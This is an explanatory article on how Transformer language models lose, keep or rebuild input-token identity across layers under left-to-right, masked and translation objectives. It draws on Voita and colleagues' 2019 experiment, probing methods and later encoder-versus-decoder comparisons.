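# How language models lose, keep or rebuild the identity of an input token from layer to layer, and how the training objective decides which

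## Token identity, layers and training objectives: the background

The Transformer is the neural network design behind almost all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries, and holds one vector of numbers for each position. At the start, that vector identifies the token exactly. Each layer then rewrites the vector, and after the last layer it may serve a different purpose, such as predicting the next word. Token identity means which vocabulary entry is at a given input position. How much of it survives seems to depend on the training task. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) found that token identity faded steadily in a next-word predictor, faded and returned in a model that fills in blanks, and mostly survived in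 the encoder of a translation system.

### From token to hidden state

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the Transformer for machine translation. In the base model, a lookup table holds a row of 512 learned numbers for each vocabulary entry. The network fetches each token's row, called its embedding, and adds a vector that encodes the token's position. The word "were" therefore enters with the same embedding in every sentence. The vector for a position after a given layer is called that position's hidden state.

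A layer has two parts. In the first, self-attention, every position computes a query, a key and a value from its current state, each by a matrix multiplication. The network takes the dot product of one position's query with the keys of all the positions it can attend to, scales the results and converts them into weights that sum to one. That position then receives the weighted average of the values. The original model ran eight such operations, called heads, side by side in each layer. The second part, a small feed-forward network, transforms each position separately, so content moves between positions only in self-attention.

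The attention and feed-forward parts of a layer each add their output to their input through a residual connection, and a rescaling step (layer normalisation) follows. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Leaving the rescaling aside, it equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. On their account, information stays in the stream until a layer deletes it, for instance by adding the negative of what is already there. They report hints that some neurons and attention heads do this, perhaps because the stream has far fewer dimensions than the layers have results to store in it. A token's identity therefore stays in the stream by default. If it becomes hard to find in the upper layers, training has led the layers either to delete it or to add so much that the embedding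 is only a small part of the sum.

### Three training objectives

Take the sentence "The dogs were loud" and treat each word as one token. The three kinds of model handle it as follows.

| | Left-to-right language model | Masked language model | Translation encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | "The dogs were" | "The dogs", a mask symbol, "loud" | "The dogs were loud" |
| Output to predict | "loud" | "were" | "Die Hunde waren laut" |
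| Where the loss applies | at "were", the last input position | at the masked position | at the decoder's positions, none in the encoder |
| Positions open to attention | the same and earlier ones | all | all |
| What reads the top layer | an output layer over the vocabulary | an output layer over the vocabulary | the decoder |

The loss is the number that training reduces. Here, it is higher when the model gives the correct token a lower probability. For a left-to-right model, training computes this loss at every position of a text at once, and the correct token is always the next one. When "loud" follows "were", the state at "were" therefore has to change from representing "were" to predicting "loud".

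*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) trains a model in which each position can draw on context from both sides. Plain next-word prediction is unsuitable for this because two-way attention would let the model see the word it has to predict. The paper's masked language model is instead trained on corrupted input. The procedure selects 15% of the positions at random, replaces the token with the mask symbol at 80% of those and with a random token at 10%, and leaves it unchanged at the remaining 10%. The model must predict the original token from the final hidden state at every selected position, and only at those positions. The output token therefore belongs to the same position as the input token, whereas in a left-to-right model it belongs to the next position.

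In a translation model, the decoder, a second stack of layers, produces the German sentence one token at a time. Each decoder layer attends to the encoder's top-layer states. The encoder makes no predictions of its own, so all of its training signal comes back through that attention.

### The two roles of a hidden state

A hidden state may have to do two things. It leads to the output at its own position (the prediction role), and it supplies other positions with information through its keys and values (the state role). Voita and colleagues drew this distinction in 2019. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, give it a precise form for left-to-right models. Write ℓⱼ for the loss at position j and ∇ᵢ for the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights, as it flows through the computation at position i. Up to a constant factor,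 position i then contributes

∇ᵢℓᵢ + Σⱼ₌ᵢ₊₁ ∇ᵢℓⱼ

to the training update, where the sum runs over all later positions. The first term improves the prediction at position i itself. The sum improves what position i offers to later ones. Both terms shape the same vector, and Monea and colleagues hypothesise that they compete for it.

The balance between the roles differs by objective and by layer. In a left-to-right model, attention in each layer reads the states that enter that layer, so no other position reads the last layer's output, which is used only for prediction. In a masked language model, about 85% of positions carry no loss on any given training pass, and their states matter only because other positions read them. At every layer, a translation encoder has only the state role, and a decoder reads its output to find a German counterpart for each English word. A trace of "were" in a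 middle layer could therefore serve either role. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026) makes the related point that standard interpretability tools cannot easily separate the computations for the two roles while one vector carries both.

### Mutual information

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one variable tells about another. The entropy H(T) of a token T is the uncertainty about it before any observation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once a representation R is known. The mutual information is the difference:

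I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Suppose a text contains only the words "is", "are", "was" and "were", all equally frequent. Identifying one of the four takes two yes-or-no answers, so the entropy is 2 bits. If the hidden states of the four words fall in four separate clusters, the cluster identifies the word and carries 2 bits about it. If the clusters merge in pairs, the cluster only narrows the word to two candidates and carries 1 bit. If all four merge, it carries 0 bits. You can't tell from the number of bits which distinction was lost. Merging "is" with "was" and "are" with "were" loses tense but keeps singular apart from plural, while merging "is" with "are" and "was" with "were" keeps tense but loses the difference between singular and plural, and both leave 1 bit.

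The clusters matter in this example because a hidden state is a list of hundreds of real numbers, and two different inputs will almost never produce exactly the same list. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that if no two states ever coincide, some function maps each state back to its word, and even to its whole sentence. (They set aside the finite precision of computer arithmetic.) By that argument, a trained network would lose no token identity at any layer if we measured the exact vectors. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) prove in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the mutual information between input and layer is vacuous in a deterministic network. They also show that earlier estimates, which sorted activations into bins, had really measured how closely inputs cluster. When an estimate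 of this kind falls from one layer to the next, the states of different tokens have moved too close together for the bins or clusters to separate, but the states may still differ.

### The information bottleneck and the data-processing inequality

Why would training push states together at all? One answer goes back to Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, who asked for a short code for a signal X that preserves as much information as possible about another signal Y. If Z is the code, the method minimises

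I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

where the first term counts what the code retains of the input, the second counts what it tells about the output, and β sets the rate of exchange between them. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, treated each layer of a deep network as such a code. The choice of Y then decides which parts of the input are worth keeping. For a left-to-right model Y is the next token. The current token certainly bears on it ("Barack" makes "Obama" likely, in an example from Elhage and colleagues), but plenty of distinctions between current tokens barely change what follows, and on the bottleneck view the network should drop those. For a masked language model Y is the original token at the selected position itself.

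The evidence that trained networks behave as the bottleneck theory describes is mixed. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees convergence to an optimal bottleneck, that residual connections tend to inhibit compression, and that even late layers of language models contain very rich information. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) gives the theory more support. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, it found the two predicted phases, a rise in information about the output and then a fall in information about the input. But it observed these phases over the course of pretraining, not as a sentence passed through the layers of a finished model. The theory seems best read as describing a pressure to compress that each training objective exerts and the residual stream works against.

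The data-processing inequality is on firmer ground, since it is a theorem. If Z₂ depends on X only through Z₁, then

I(X; Z₂) ≤ I(X; Z₁)

so processing can lose information about X and can never add any. Let X be the input sentence and let Z₁ and Z₂ be two successive layers, each taken whole, with the states of all positions together. The network computes the second layer from the first and from nothing else. Whatever the whole first layer has lost about the sentence, the second cannot regain.

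This limit doesn't apply to a single position, because its next state also depends on the states at other positions. Suppose that after some layer the state at the third position of "The dogs were loud" no longer separates "were" from "was". In a model with two-way attention, the next layer can restore the distinction in two ways. The state at "loud" may have picked up a copy of "were" in an earlier layer, which attention can fetch. Attention can also use the plural "dogs", which makes "were" the likelier verb. More generally, Voita and colleagues note that information about the input can't fall and then rise across entire layers, but when it does so for one token, this suggests that the extra information came from other tokens in the context. In a left-to-right model, only the second way is available. Earlier positions never had access to the third token, so they hold no copy of it, and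 the third position can recover at most what the preceding words already made predictable.

The theorem applies to exact information, but experiments measure only what some limited procedure can extract. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proves that the inequality fails for the information available to an agent that learns from finite data, because processing can make a signal more useful to that agent. A measured recovery of token identity near the output therefore has two possible explanations. The position may have received information from its neighbours, or a later layer may have made information the position already held easier to extract.

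### What a probe or a nearest-neighbour test establishes

Most of the evidence on token identity comes from probes, small classifiers that researchers train on the hidden states of a frozen network. A linear probe multiplies the hidden state by one learned matrix and picks the highest-scoring token. If it succeeds on text held out from its training, the token's identity can be recovered linearly from the state. Later layers could recover it too, because attention heads and feed-forward networks also begin with a linear projection of the hidden state, but the probe's success doesn't show that they use it. If a linear probe fails, identity may still be encoded nonlinearly.

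A non-linear probe, usually a network with one or more hidden layers of its own, can undo some of the tangle. Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the most accurate probe available. The error of any probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information,

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

where H_q is the probe's average loss on the true labels, and a better probe brings the bound closer to the true value. The usual objection is that a powerful probe may learn the task by itself instead of revealing what the state encodes. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, since in terms of information there is no difference between the two. They concede, though, that a simple probe may show whether the information has a structure that other components can easily exploit, and they recommend that future work define ease of extraction properly. *Conditional probing* (2021) goes further and concludes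 that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing at all. It measures usable information, the part that a specified family of classifiers can extract. For a question about layers this seems the more sensible target, given that the exact quantity may never change.

Even strong probes underestimate how much information a representation holds. Pimentel and colleagues trained deep probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, once from BERT's hidden states and once from fastText vectors, which are fixed for each word and ignore context. They proved that BERT's states hold at least as much of this information as the fixed vectors. Yet in six of the eleven languages their estimate for BERT was no higher than for fastText, and in most of those six it was lower. The probes had too little data to find what was there, so a failed probe is much weaker evidence than a successful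 one.

A nearest-neighbour test needs no training. The researcher takes a hidden state, finds the closest vectors in a reference set, and checks whether they belong to the same token. If they do, token identity is the main influence on distances in that space. The test can fail because other properties, such as syntax, now have more influence on those distances. It can also fail when every token is still distinct, because the layers may have rotated the whole space away from the reference embeddings.

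In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) show that two ways of matching the same hidden states to input tokens can give very different results. They passed 408 text examples, containing 21,723 tokens, through the twelve layers of BERT and tried to match each hidden state to the right input embedding. With a plain nearest-neighbour lookup, the states stayed close to their own embeddings up to layer 4, after which the share of correct matches fell steadily. The team then trained a linear map from hidden states back to input embeddings and repeated the lookup using cosine distance, which depends on the angle between vectors. At the last layer, this recovered 93% of the tokens. The candidates in each lookup were only the tokens of the same input, 58 on average, which made the task far easier than choosing from BERT's vocabulary of 30,000.

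## The 2019 experiment that trained one architecture on three objectives

Voita and colleagues trained all their models themselves and varied as little as possible between them. A published BERT and a published translation model differ in size, data and vocabulary as well as training objective, so comparing them would reveal little about the objective's effect.

### The models, and what still differed between them

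Every model had the base configuration of the original Transformer, with six layers, eight attention heads, 512 numbers per hidden state and 2,048 in the inner layer of the feed-forward network. The translation model also had a six-layer decoder, which the analysis excluded, while the two language models had only the encoder stack. The training text, released by the annual machine translation competition WMT, comprised 5.8 million English-German and 40.8 million English-French sentence pairs. The language models trained only on the English side. Models for all three objectives shared one English vocabulary of about 32,000 subwords (whole words or fragments of words) and started from the same initial weights.

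The team held back 2.8 million of the English-French pairs and used the English sentences for the analysis. They repeated the experiments with 2.5 and 5.8 million English-German pairs, with 2.5, 5.8 and 38 million English-French pairs, and with different random initialisations, and report that the findings held every time. The curves described below come from the models trained on all 5.8 million English-German pairs.

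The three models differed in more than their prediction targets. The masked model trained for a million steps, as BERT had, while the others trained until they converged. Only the masked model read corrupted text, and only the left-to-right model was prevented from attending to later positions. Each "objective" in the study therefore combines a prediction target, a direction of attention, a kind of input noise and a training length. The curves alone don't show which of these produces a given difference.

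### Estimating the surviving bits

Earlier information-bottleneck experiments used tiny networks, with at most 12 neurons in a layer, and sorted each neuron's activation into bins. That fails for 512 numbers, since even two bins per number would give 2⁵¹² possible cells. Voita and colleagues grouped whole hidden states into clusters instead, in four steps:

1. They took the 1,000 most frequent subwords and collected the hidden states of 5 million occurrences, at every layer of every model.
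2. They ran k-means on each layer's states. This algorithm places a chosen number of centres, here 10,000, assigns each state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its states, and repeats.
3. They replaced each state with the number of its cluster and counted how often each token fell into each cluster.
4. From those counts they computed the mutual information between the token T and the cluster C.

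The last step uses the formula

I(T; C) = Σₜ Σ_c p(t, c) log₂ [ p(t, c) / (p(t) p(c)) ]

where p(t, c) is the share of all occurrences that are token t and lie in cluster c. There are ten times as many clusters as tokens, so a word can spread over many clusters at no cost. The estimate falls only where different words share a cluster.

With 1,000 possible tokens, the result can't exceed log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The actual limit is lower because some tokens are far more common than others. It is about 7.5 bits if token frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common token is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on.

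The method has two limitations. It covers only about 3% of the vocabulary, and rare words might behave differently. The method doesn't require this restriction, since *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) applied the same estimator to a recurrent network with one sample of the 1,000 most frequent words and another drawn at random from a scaled frequency distribution. The more serious limitation is that k-means captures only coarse geometry. If a layer stores the current token in a few directions with little spread, and its prediction of the next token in many directions with a large spread, the clusters will follow the prediction. The estimate for the current token will then drop, even though a linear probe could still read that token easily.

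### Three curves

In the main test, the masked language model received complete sentences with no mask symbols, so the correct output at every position was the input token.

In the left-to-right model, the estimated information about the current token fell steadily from the bottom layer to the top. It also fell in the translation encoder, but much less sharply. In the masked model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues called the falling phase context encoding and the rising phase token reconstruction.

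The first two results matched the researchers' expectations, but the masked model's result surprised them. Its recovery of token identity could mean that the position regained information from its neighbours, as the researchers believed, or that the top layers amplified a faint trace the position had kept.

Later measurements on published models only partly match the 2019 result. *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information* (2025) tested how well tokens could be recovered from each layer of RoBERTa-large, a masked model, and OPT, a left-to-right one. In RoBERTa-large, recoverability declined gradually from the first layer to the last and did not rise again near the output. In OPT, it rose sharply, peaked in the middle layers and then declined. OPT can hardly have gained information about the token in its early layers, because a left-to-right model has no other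 copy of the token to draw on. More likely, the token became easier to extract with that particular measure. The late decline in OPT matches the 2019 result, but the lack of a late rise in RoBERTa-large does not. The two studies differ in model size, data and measure, and any of these could explain the mismatch.

### When the input token is wrong

At a visible position, the input and output are the same token, so the first test can't distinguish keeping the input from predicting the output. Voita and colleagues ran a second test in which the two tokens differ. For the left-to-right model, they compared the current token with the next one. For the masked model, they corrupted the text as in training and kept only the positions where a random token had replaced the original. If "green" replaces "were" in "The dogs were loud", the input at that position is "green" and the correct output is "were".

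In both models, information about the input token fell from layer to layer while information about the output token rose. The two processes were more distinct in the masked model. The translation encoder has no output token of its own, so it shows only the loss of input information.

This test helps explain the recovery in the main curve. The top layers of a masked model predict which token belongs at a position. The prediction matches the input token when that token is correct, so the estimated information about the input rises, but when the token is wrong the prediction differs from it and the information keeps falling. The fall is weaker evidence here than in the main test, because training rewards the model for predicting a different token in place of a randomly inserted one.

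### Nearest neighbours among confusable words

Mutual information is hard to estimate from finite samples in hundreds of dimensions, as Voita and colleagues acknowledge, so they checked the result by other means. For a nearest-neighbour test, they drew 100 words at random from the 5,000 most frequent vocabulary entries (the paper's appendix gives 200 groups). For each word, they collected the hidden states of 1,000 occurrences, then added those of 9,000 occurrences of the ten tokens closest to it in the model's embedding table. For "is", these tokens include "are", "was" and "were". For each state of the chosen word, they measured what share of its closest neighbours among the 10,000 states belonged to the same word. If neighbours were picked at random, the share would be about 10%.

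The resulting curves looked very similar to those from the clusters. This agreement is useful because the test uses no clusters and includes words outside the top 1,000. The other limitation remains, since neighbours, like clusters, depend on whatever dominates the distances. The competitors also came from each model's own embedding table, so the test may have been harder for some models than for others.

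The team also plotted the states of "is", "are", "was" and "were" with t-SNE, a method that maps high-dimensional points onto a plane and tries to keep close neighbours together. The four words mixed more and more in the upper layers of the left-to-right model and the translation encoder, but ended up separate in the masked model. For the masked model's plot, the team masked 15% of the tokens. The masked positions formed a separate cluster in the first layer, then moved layer by layer towards the words that had been masked.

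These results also suggested an explanation for Zhang and Bowman's (2018) odd finding that untrained recurrent networks were better than trained ones at identifying the input word. If training causes a network to drop parts of its input, an untrained network would keep more of it.

### Measuring change with canonical correlation

The cluster and neighbour analyses each test one property. To measure how much a layer changes the states overall, Voita and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis, which compares two sets of measurements on the same items. Here the items are more than 100,000 token occurrences, and the two sets are, for example, their states after layer 3 and after layer 4.

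Put the first set in a matrix X₁ and the second in X₂, with one column per token. The method looks for a weighted sum of the rows of X₁ and a weighted sum of the rows of X₂ that correlate as strongly as possible across the tokens:

ρ₁ = max corr(w₁ᵀX₁, w₂ᵀX₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights. It then finds the next most strongly correlated pair that is uncorrelated with the pair already found, and continues until it runs out of dimensions. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) describes this as finding new axes for both matrices that maximise the correlation between them.

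The result is a list of correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, which still has to become one number. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists the plain average as a standard choice. A plain average gives a direction that contains mostly noise the same weight as one that accounts for much of the layer's activity. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, proposed a weighted average instead:

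ρ = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ

where αᵢ reflects how much of the original representation lies along direction i. Voita and colleagues used this version and reported the distance 1 − ρ.

The distance is zero whenever one set of states is an invertible linear transformation of the other. A layer that only rotates or stretches the space therefore counts as no change, even though stretching can completely rearrange clusters and neighbours. The distance also doesn't distinguish loss from gain, because it grows both when a layer drops information about the current token and when it adds information about the context.

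The team first compared the same layer across models, using all the tokens of 5,000 sentences. Models with different objectives differed far more than models with the same objective and different random initializations. The masked model and the translation encoder were closer to each other than either was to the left-to-right model. The paper gives two possible reasons. Both models see the whole sentence, and both objectives focus on the current token, which the masked model has to restore and the translation encoder has to help translate. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two factors, and the evidence on pretraining, discussed below, has the same problem.

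They then compared consecutive layers within each model. In the translation encoder, the change from one layer to the next shrank steadily towards the top, as if each layer only refined the previous one. Neither language model showed this steady decline. This fits the idea that both replace one kind of content with another as the layers progress, although the distance between layers doesn't show what that content is.

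### Frequent and rare tokens

Repeating the layer-to-layer comparison for groups of tokens showed a clear effect of frequency. In the left-to-right model and the translation encoder, frequent tokens changed more than rare ones at every layer. In the left-to-right model the gap narrowed towards the top, perhaps because the upper layers mainly represent the next word, so the frequency of the current one matters less. In the masked model, however, rare tokens changed more during reconstruction, and the two phases stood out even more clearly than in the main curves. Sorting tokens by part of speech gave similar results, with common types such as prepositions and conjunctions changing more and influencing other tokens less.

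Voita and colleagues measured a token's influence by blocking attention to it at a single layer and recording how far the other tokens' states moved. Rare tokens generally had more influence than frequent ones. This difference was extreme in the first layer of the translation encoder and in every layer of the left-to-right model, but absent from the lower layers of the masked model.

They suspected that input noise was the reason, because a model trained on masked and random tokens learns not to rely on a striking word without first using the context. To test this, they trained new translation and left-to-right models in which each input token had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one. The extreme influence of rare tokens disappeared. They concluded that it had been a form of overfitting, and that overfitting probably also explained an attention head from their earlier work that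 pointed to the rarest word in each sentence.

This is the only part of the study that separates the effect of noise in the input from the effect of what the models had to predict, and here the difference between the models came from the noise. The team reported the effect of the added noise only on influence, so it is unknown how much of the token-identity curves the noise would explain.

### Position, neighbouring words and syntax

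Information about position, the other part of a Transformer's input, also faded across the layers. Voita and colleagues took occurrences of the same word, found the five with the closest representations to each one, and measured how much their positions in their sentences differed. The translation encoder preserved position best, and a plot of its last layer still showed occurrences of "it" ordered by position. The ordering weakened much more in the two language models.

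Newer work with a finer measure supports this for masked models. *Give it Space!* (2026) trained linear probes on a masked encoder that receives explicit position information. The probes could read position up to the second-to-last layer but hardly at all in the last one. The paper concludes that the last layer discards position to prepare for the masked-word task. In the earlier study, distances between states had suggested a more gradual decline. Both results would fit if position first loses its influence on the distances and only later becomes unreadable. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models.

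The same neighbour test can track how much the adjacent words affect which states lie close together. In the left-to-right model, the identity of the previous word mattered less and less from layer to layer, while the identity of the next word mattered more. In the masked model, both mattered more up to the second layer and then less.

To study syntax, the team used supertags from combinatory categorial grammar, a theory in which a word's tag lists what the word combines with. The tag of a transitive verb such as "chased" is (S\NP)/NP, meaning the verb needs a noun phrase on its right and another on its left to make a sentence. Such a tag can be split into a left part, about the words before the verb, and a right part, about the words after it. The left-to-right model first accumulated information about the left part, then lost it while information about the right part formed. In the masked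 model, the tag as a whole mattered less in the higher layers.

Together, these tests make the main finding more credible because several properties follow the course the theory predicts for each model, and some of them, such as the next word or half a supertag, are unrelated to the cluster estimate.

### The pretraining hypothesis

In 2019, systems that classify text or label words usually started from masked models, which did better in that role than left-to-right models. Voita and colleagues offered a hypothesis to explain this, but didn't test it on any downstream task. They argued that a good encoder should represent each token and its surroundings. In their account, the top layer of a left-to-right model has lost some of the information about the current token and those before it, and the model never has access to the words that follow. A masked model uses context from both sides and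 has rebuilt the token's identity by the top layer.

The explanation combines a claim about lost identity with a claim about missing context. Testing it properly first requires knowing whether masked models are better encoders when everything else is equal.

*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest comparison. Its Ettin suite pairs a masked encoder with a decoder, meaning a left-to-right language model, at six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair have the same layers and train on the same data in the same order, up to 2 trillion tokens. They differ only in the prediction task and the direction of attention. The table gives accuracy on MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another; a ranking score for finding relevant passages in MS MARCO; and an average over ten tasks that usually suit generative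 models.

| Parameters | MNLI, encoder | MNLI, decoder | Retrieval, encoder | Retrieval, decoder | Generative, encoder | Generative, decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5 | 77.6 | 30.9 | 29.1 | 35.1 | 36.4 |
| 32 million | 83.4 | 80.4 | 35.1 | 32.9 | 36.6 | 38.7 |
| 68 million | 87.0 | 83.9 | 38.2 | 36.1 | 39.1 | 41.8 |
| 150 million | 89.2 | 85.6 | 40.0 | 37.7 | 42.9 | 46.2 |
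| 400 million | 91.3 | 88.2 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| 1 billion | 91.8 | 89.9 | 43.4 | 41.7 | 50.7 | 59.0 |

The encoder outscores the decoder on classification and retrieval at every size. On MNLI, the 150-million-parameter encoder beats the 400-million-parameter decoder. The decoder leads on the generative tasks, and its lead grows from 1.3 points to 8.3.

Weller and colleagues also trained the finished decoders further as masked models, on up to 50 billion more tokens. Some effects of the original objective remained. At 400 million parameters, the retrieval score rose from 39.9 to 41.4, close to the encoder's 42.2, but MNLI accuracy fell from 88.2 to 87.6.

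The observation behind the hypothesis holds up, but the Ettin comparison doesn't establish the explanation. It didn't measure token identity, and its pairs differ in two ways at once, as the 2019 models did. An encoder could outperform a decoder because its states keep the token, because they include the words to the right, or for both reasons.

### Lost identity or missing context?

Tasks that depend mainly on the individual token can help separate the two claims. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters and fine-tuned all of them with two-way attention. Masked pretraining gave clearly better results on sentence classification and question answering. On token classification, where a model labels each word (as part of a person's name, for example), left-to-right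 pretraining did just as well, and at 610 million parameters it did substantially better. If left-to-right training damaged encoders by erasing the token, the damage should be greatest on these tasks. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that labelling words depends less on two-way context, which would make missing context the better explanation. The evidence isn't conclusive, because fine-tuning adjusts every layer and may restore token information that pretraining had weakened.

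In *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) tested the claim about identity more directly. They trained large masked models with and without the unchanged target tokens of BERT's procedure, then applied the 2019 cluster estimator. Models that had to predict unchanged tokens showed the reconstruction phase, in which information about the input token recovers, in their last few layers. A model trained with only mask symbols showed no such phase.

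Yet the model without reconstruction was a slightly better starting point for most tasks. Adding unchanged targets for a further 5% of tokens lowered accuracy from 84.5 to 84.2 on MNLI and from 91.6 to 91.0 on QNLI, a question-answering test, but raised it from 92.8 to 93.3 on SST-2, a sentiment test. The team lacked the resources to repeat the pretraining with several random seeds, so gaps this small don't show that reconstruction does harm, but the results do show that a masked model can be a good encoder without it. This is strong evidence against the identity half of the hypothesis.

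Boukhari (2026), in *Predict and Reconstruct*, argues that masked training ties representations too closely to the surface form of words, at the expense of meaning. He added a second objective, which has the model predict internal representations instead of tokens. This spread the sentence vectors more evenly through the space, but linear probes on downstream tasks scored about the same. Neither he nor Wettig and colleagues found that the prominence of token identity made much difference to performance.

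The claim about missing context has more support, though adding two-way attention after pretraining doesn't settle the matter. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that adding it to a left-to-right model isn't enough to improve the model's word representations and may weaken the information they hold about preceding words. In *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026) gave their decoders two-way attention, then trained both encoders and decoders to produce sentence vectors. The encoders still led in both languages and at both sizes, by 1.5 to 4.9 points on average. They think the main reason is that masked pretraining builds each state from both sides of the sentence from the start. Their encoders and decoders also differed in some design details, so the comparison is slightly less controlled than Ettin's.

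More training data can outweigh these effects. Okada and colleagues trained their from-scratch models on 10 or 20 billion tokens. When they adapted a decoder already trained on about 10 trillion tokens, it beat the encoder in every setting, for example by 57.6 to 54.8 in English with 1 billion parameters.

There is also evidence that left-to-right training can help an encoder if masked training follows. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that a left-to-right phase followed by a masked phase beat masked training alone for the same amount of computation. Weller and colleagues suspect that this depends on the small training set of 100 billion tokens, since a left-to-right model learns from every token and makes faster progress early on. But *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) reports a benefit in encoders that had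 already finished their general training. Temporarily switching to next-word prediction while adapting these encoders to biomedical text improved average scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points in French and 0.3 to 0.8 in English.

That benefit vanished when Touchent and de la Clergerie froze the lowest eight of the 22 layers during the left-to-right phase, but remained when they froze the middle layers instead. In the 2019 curves, the left-to-right model had lost the most token information at the top. Left-to-right training could therefore improve the lower layers while specialising the upper ones for prediction, and a final masked phase would then repair the upper ones. This is a guess, because nobody has measured token identity in these encoders.

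Current left-to-right models show a similar division between layers. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) ran more than 54,000 probing evaluations on models from the Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 families. In every model, intermediate layers gave better features for downstream tasks than the final layer. This is consistent with Voita and colleagues' view that the top of a left-to-right model describes the input poorly. It also weakens their argument against using such models as encoders, because a user can take the states from a layer about 60% of the way up.

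## BERT: why a masked-word objective rebuilds the token, and how much was ever lost

The masked model in the 2019 experiment recovered the identity of visible tokens in its top layers, although it was trained mainly to predict hidden ones. BERT's corruption procedure, which that model shared, largely explains this. The procedure leaves a few of the prediction targets visible, and at those positions the best prediction is usually the token already there.

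### What the recipe rewards

BERT's training procedure selects about 150 of every 1,000 token positions as prediction targets. It replaces about 120 of these tokens with the mask symbol and 15 with random tokens, and leaves 15 unchanged. The other 850 positions also keep their true tokens but don't contribute to the loss.

Devlin and colleagues mixed in random and unchanged tokens because the mask symbol never appears in the texts a finished model processes. They left some targets unchanged "to bias the representation towards the actual observed word". The input also doesn't mark which visible tokens are targets or which are random, so in their view the network has to keep a contextual representation of every token.

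In "The dogs were loud", the input at "were" is the same whether or not that position is a target, but only targets affect the loss. Among visible targets, true and random tokens are equally common, so without considering context, a visible target token is genuine only half the time.

The context usually settles the matter, as a short calculation shows (it is the author's own, not taken from a paper). Let p be the probability that the surrounding words give to the visible word, and let V be the number of entries in the vocabulary. An unchanged target shows this word with probability p, and a random replacement shows it with probability 1/V. Since the two cases are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

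P(genuine) = p / (p + 1/V)

The middle column of the table uses this formula with V = 32,000, about the size of the 2019 vocabulary. Using BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 entries instead would hardly change the figures.

| Probability of the word in its context | Chance that it is genuine, if it is a target | Chance that it is genuine, among all visible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.997 | 0.9999 |
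| 1 in 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.9995 |
| 1 in 32,000 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 1 in a million | 0.03 | 0.65 |

Write g for the chance in the middle column and q(x) for the probability that the context gives to a word x. The prediction with the lowest expected loss is then

P(original = x) = g · [x is the visible word] + (1 − g) · q(x)

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. In other words, the best policy is to test the visible word against its context and reproduce it unless it fails. The word fails only if the context makes it less likely than a random draw from the vocabulary. In "The dogs were loud", "were" passes easily. In "The dogs green loud", "green" probably fails, and the prediction falls back on whatever the context suggests.

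Genuine words are rarely so unlikely in context that g falls far below 1. Wettig and colleagues trained a large masked model at BERT's 15% rate and measured a perplexity of 17.7 on held-out text, so its typical probability for the true word was about 1 in 18. At that probability, g is above 0.999. The incentive to reproduce the word is also strong. For a genuine word with a probability of 1 in 100, the best policy has a loss of about 0.003, while a guess from context alone has a loss of 4.6. Consistent with this, Wettig and colleagues observed that the loss on unchanged targets is very small. They also found a slightly higher loss on random tokens than on mask symbols, as the formula implies, because the best policy always gives some probability to the wrong word shown.

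The right-hand column of the table covers the state role, in which the word serves as context for other positions. Any visible token can serve as context, whether or not it is a prediction target, and only 15 in 880 visible tokens are random. If a word has a probability of one in a million, the model should treat it as probably random when predicting the token at its own position, but as probably genuine when using it as context for other positions. Such words are rare, but they show that the two roles can conflict even when the input and output tokens belong to the same position.

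The calculation explains why token identity should be prominent at the top of the network, but not why it would fade lower down. A network could carry the token unchanged through every layer, build a prediction from context alongside it, and compare the two at the end. If identity does fade in the middle layers, it is probably because it competes with other information for limited space in the hidden state.

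### Changing the mixture

The formula also gives predictions for other recipes. If a share s of the targets stay unchanged and a share r become random, a visible target is genuine with probability sp / (sp + r/V). This equals 1 with unchanged targets but no random ones, so the network can copy the visible word, and 0 with random targets but no unchanged ones, so the best prediction ignores that word. If the mask symbol replaces every target, as in masked diffusion models, visible positions carry no loss. Nothing then uses the last layer's output at those positions, so training does not directly constrain it.

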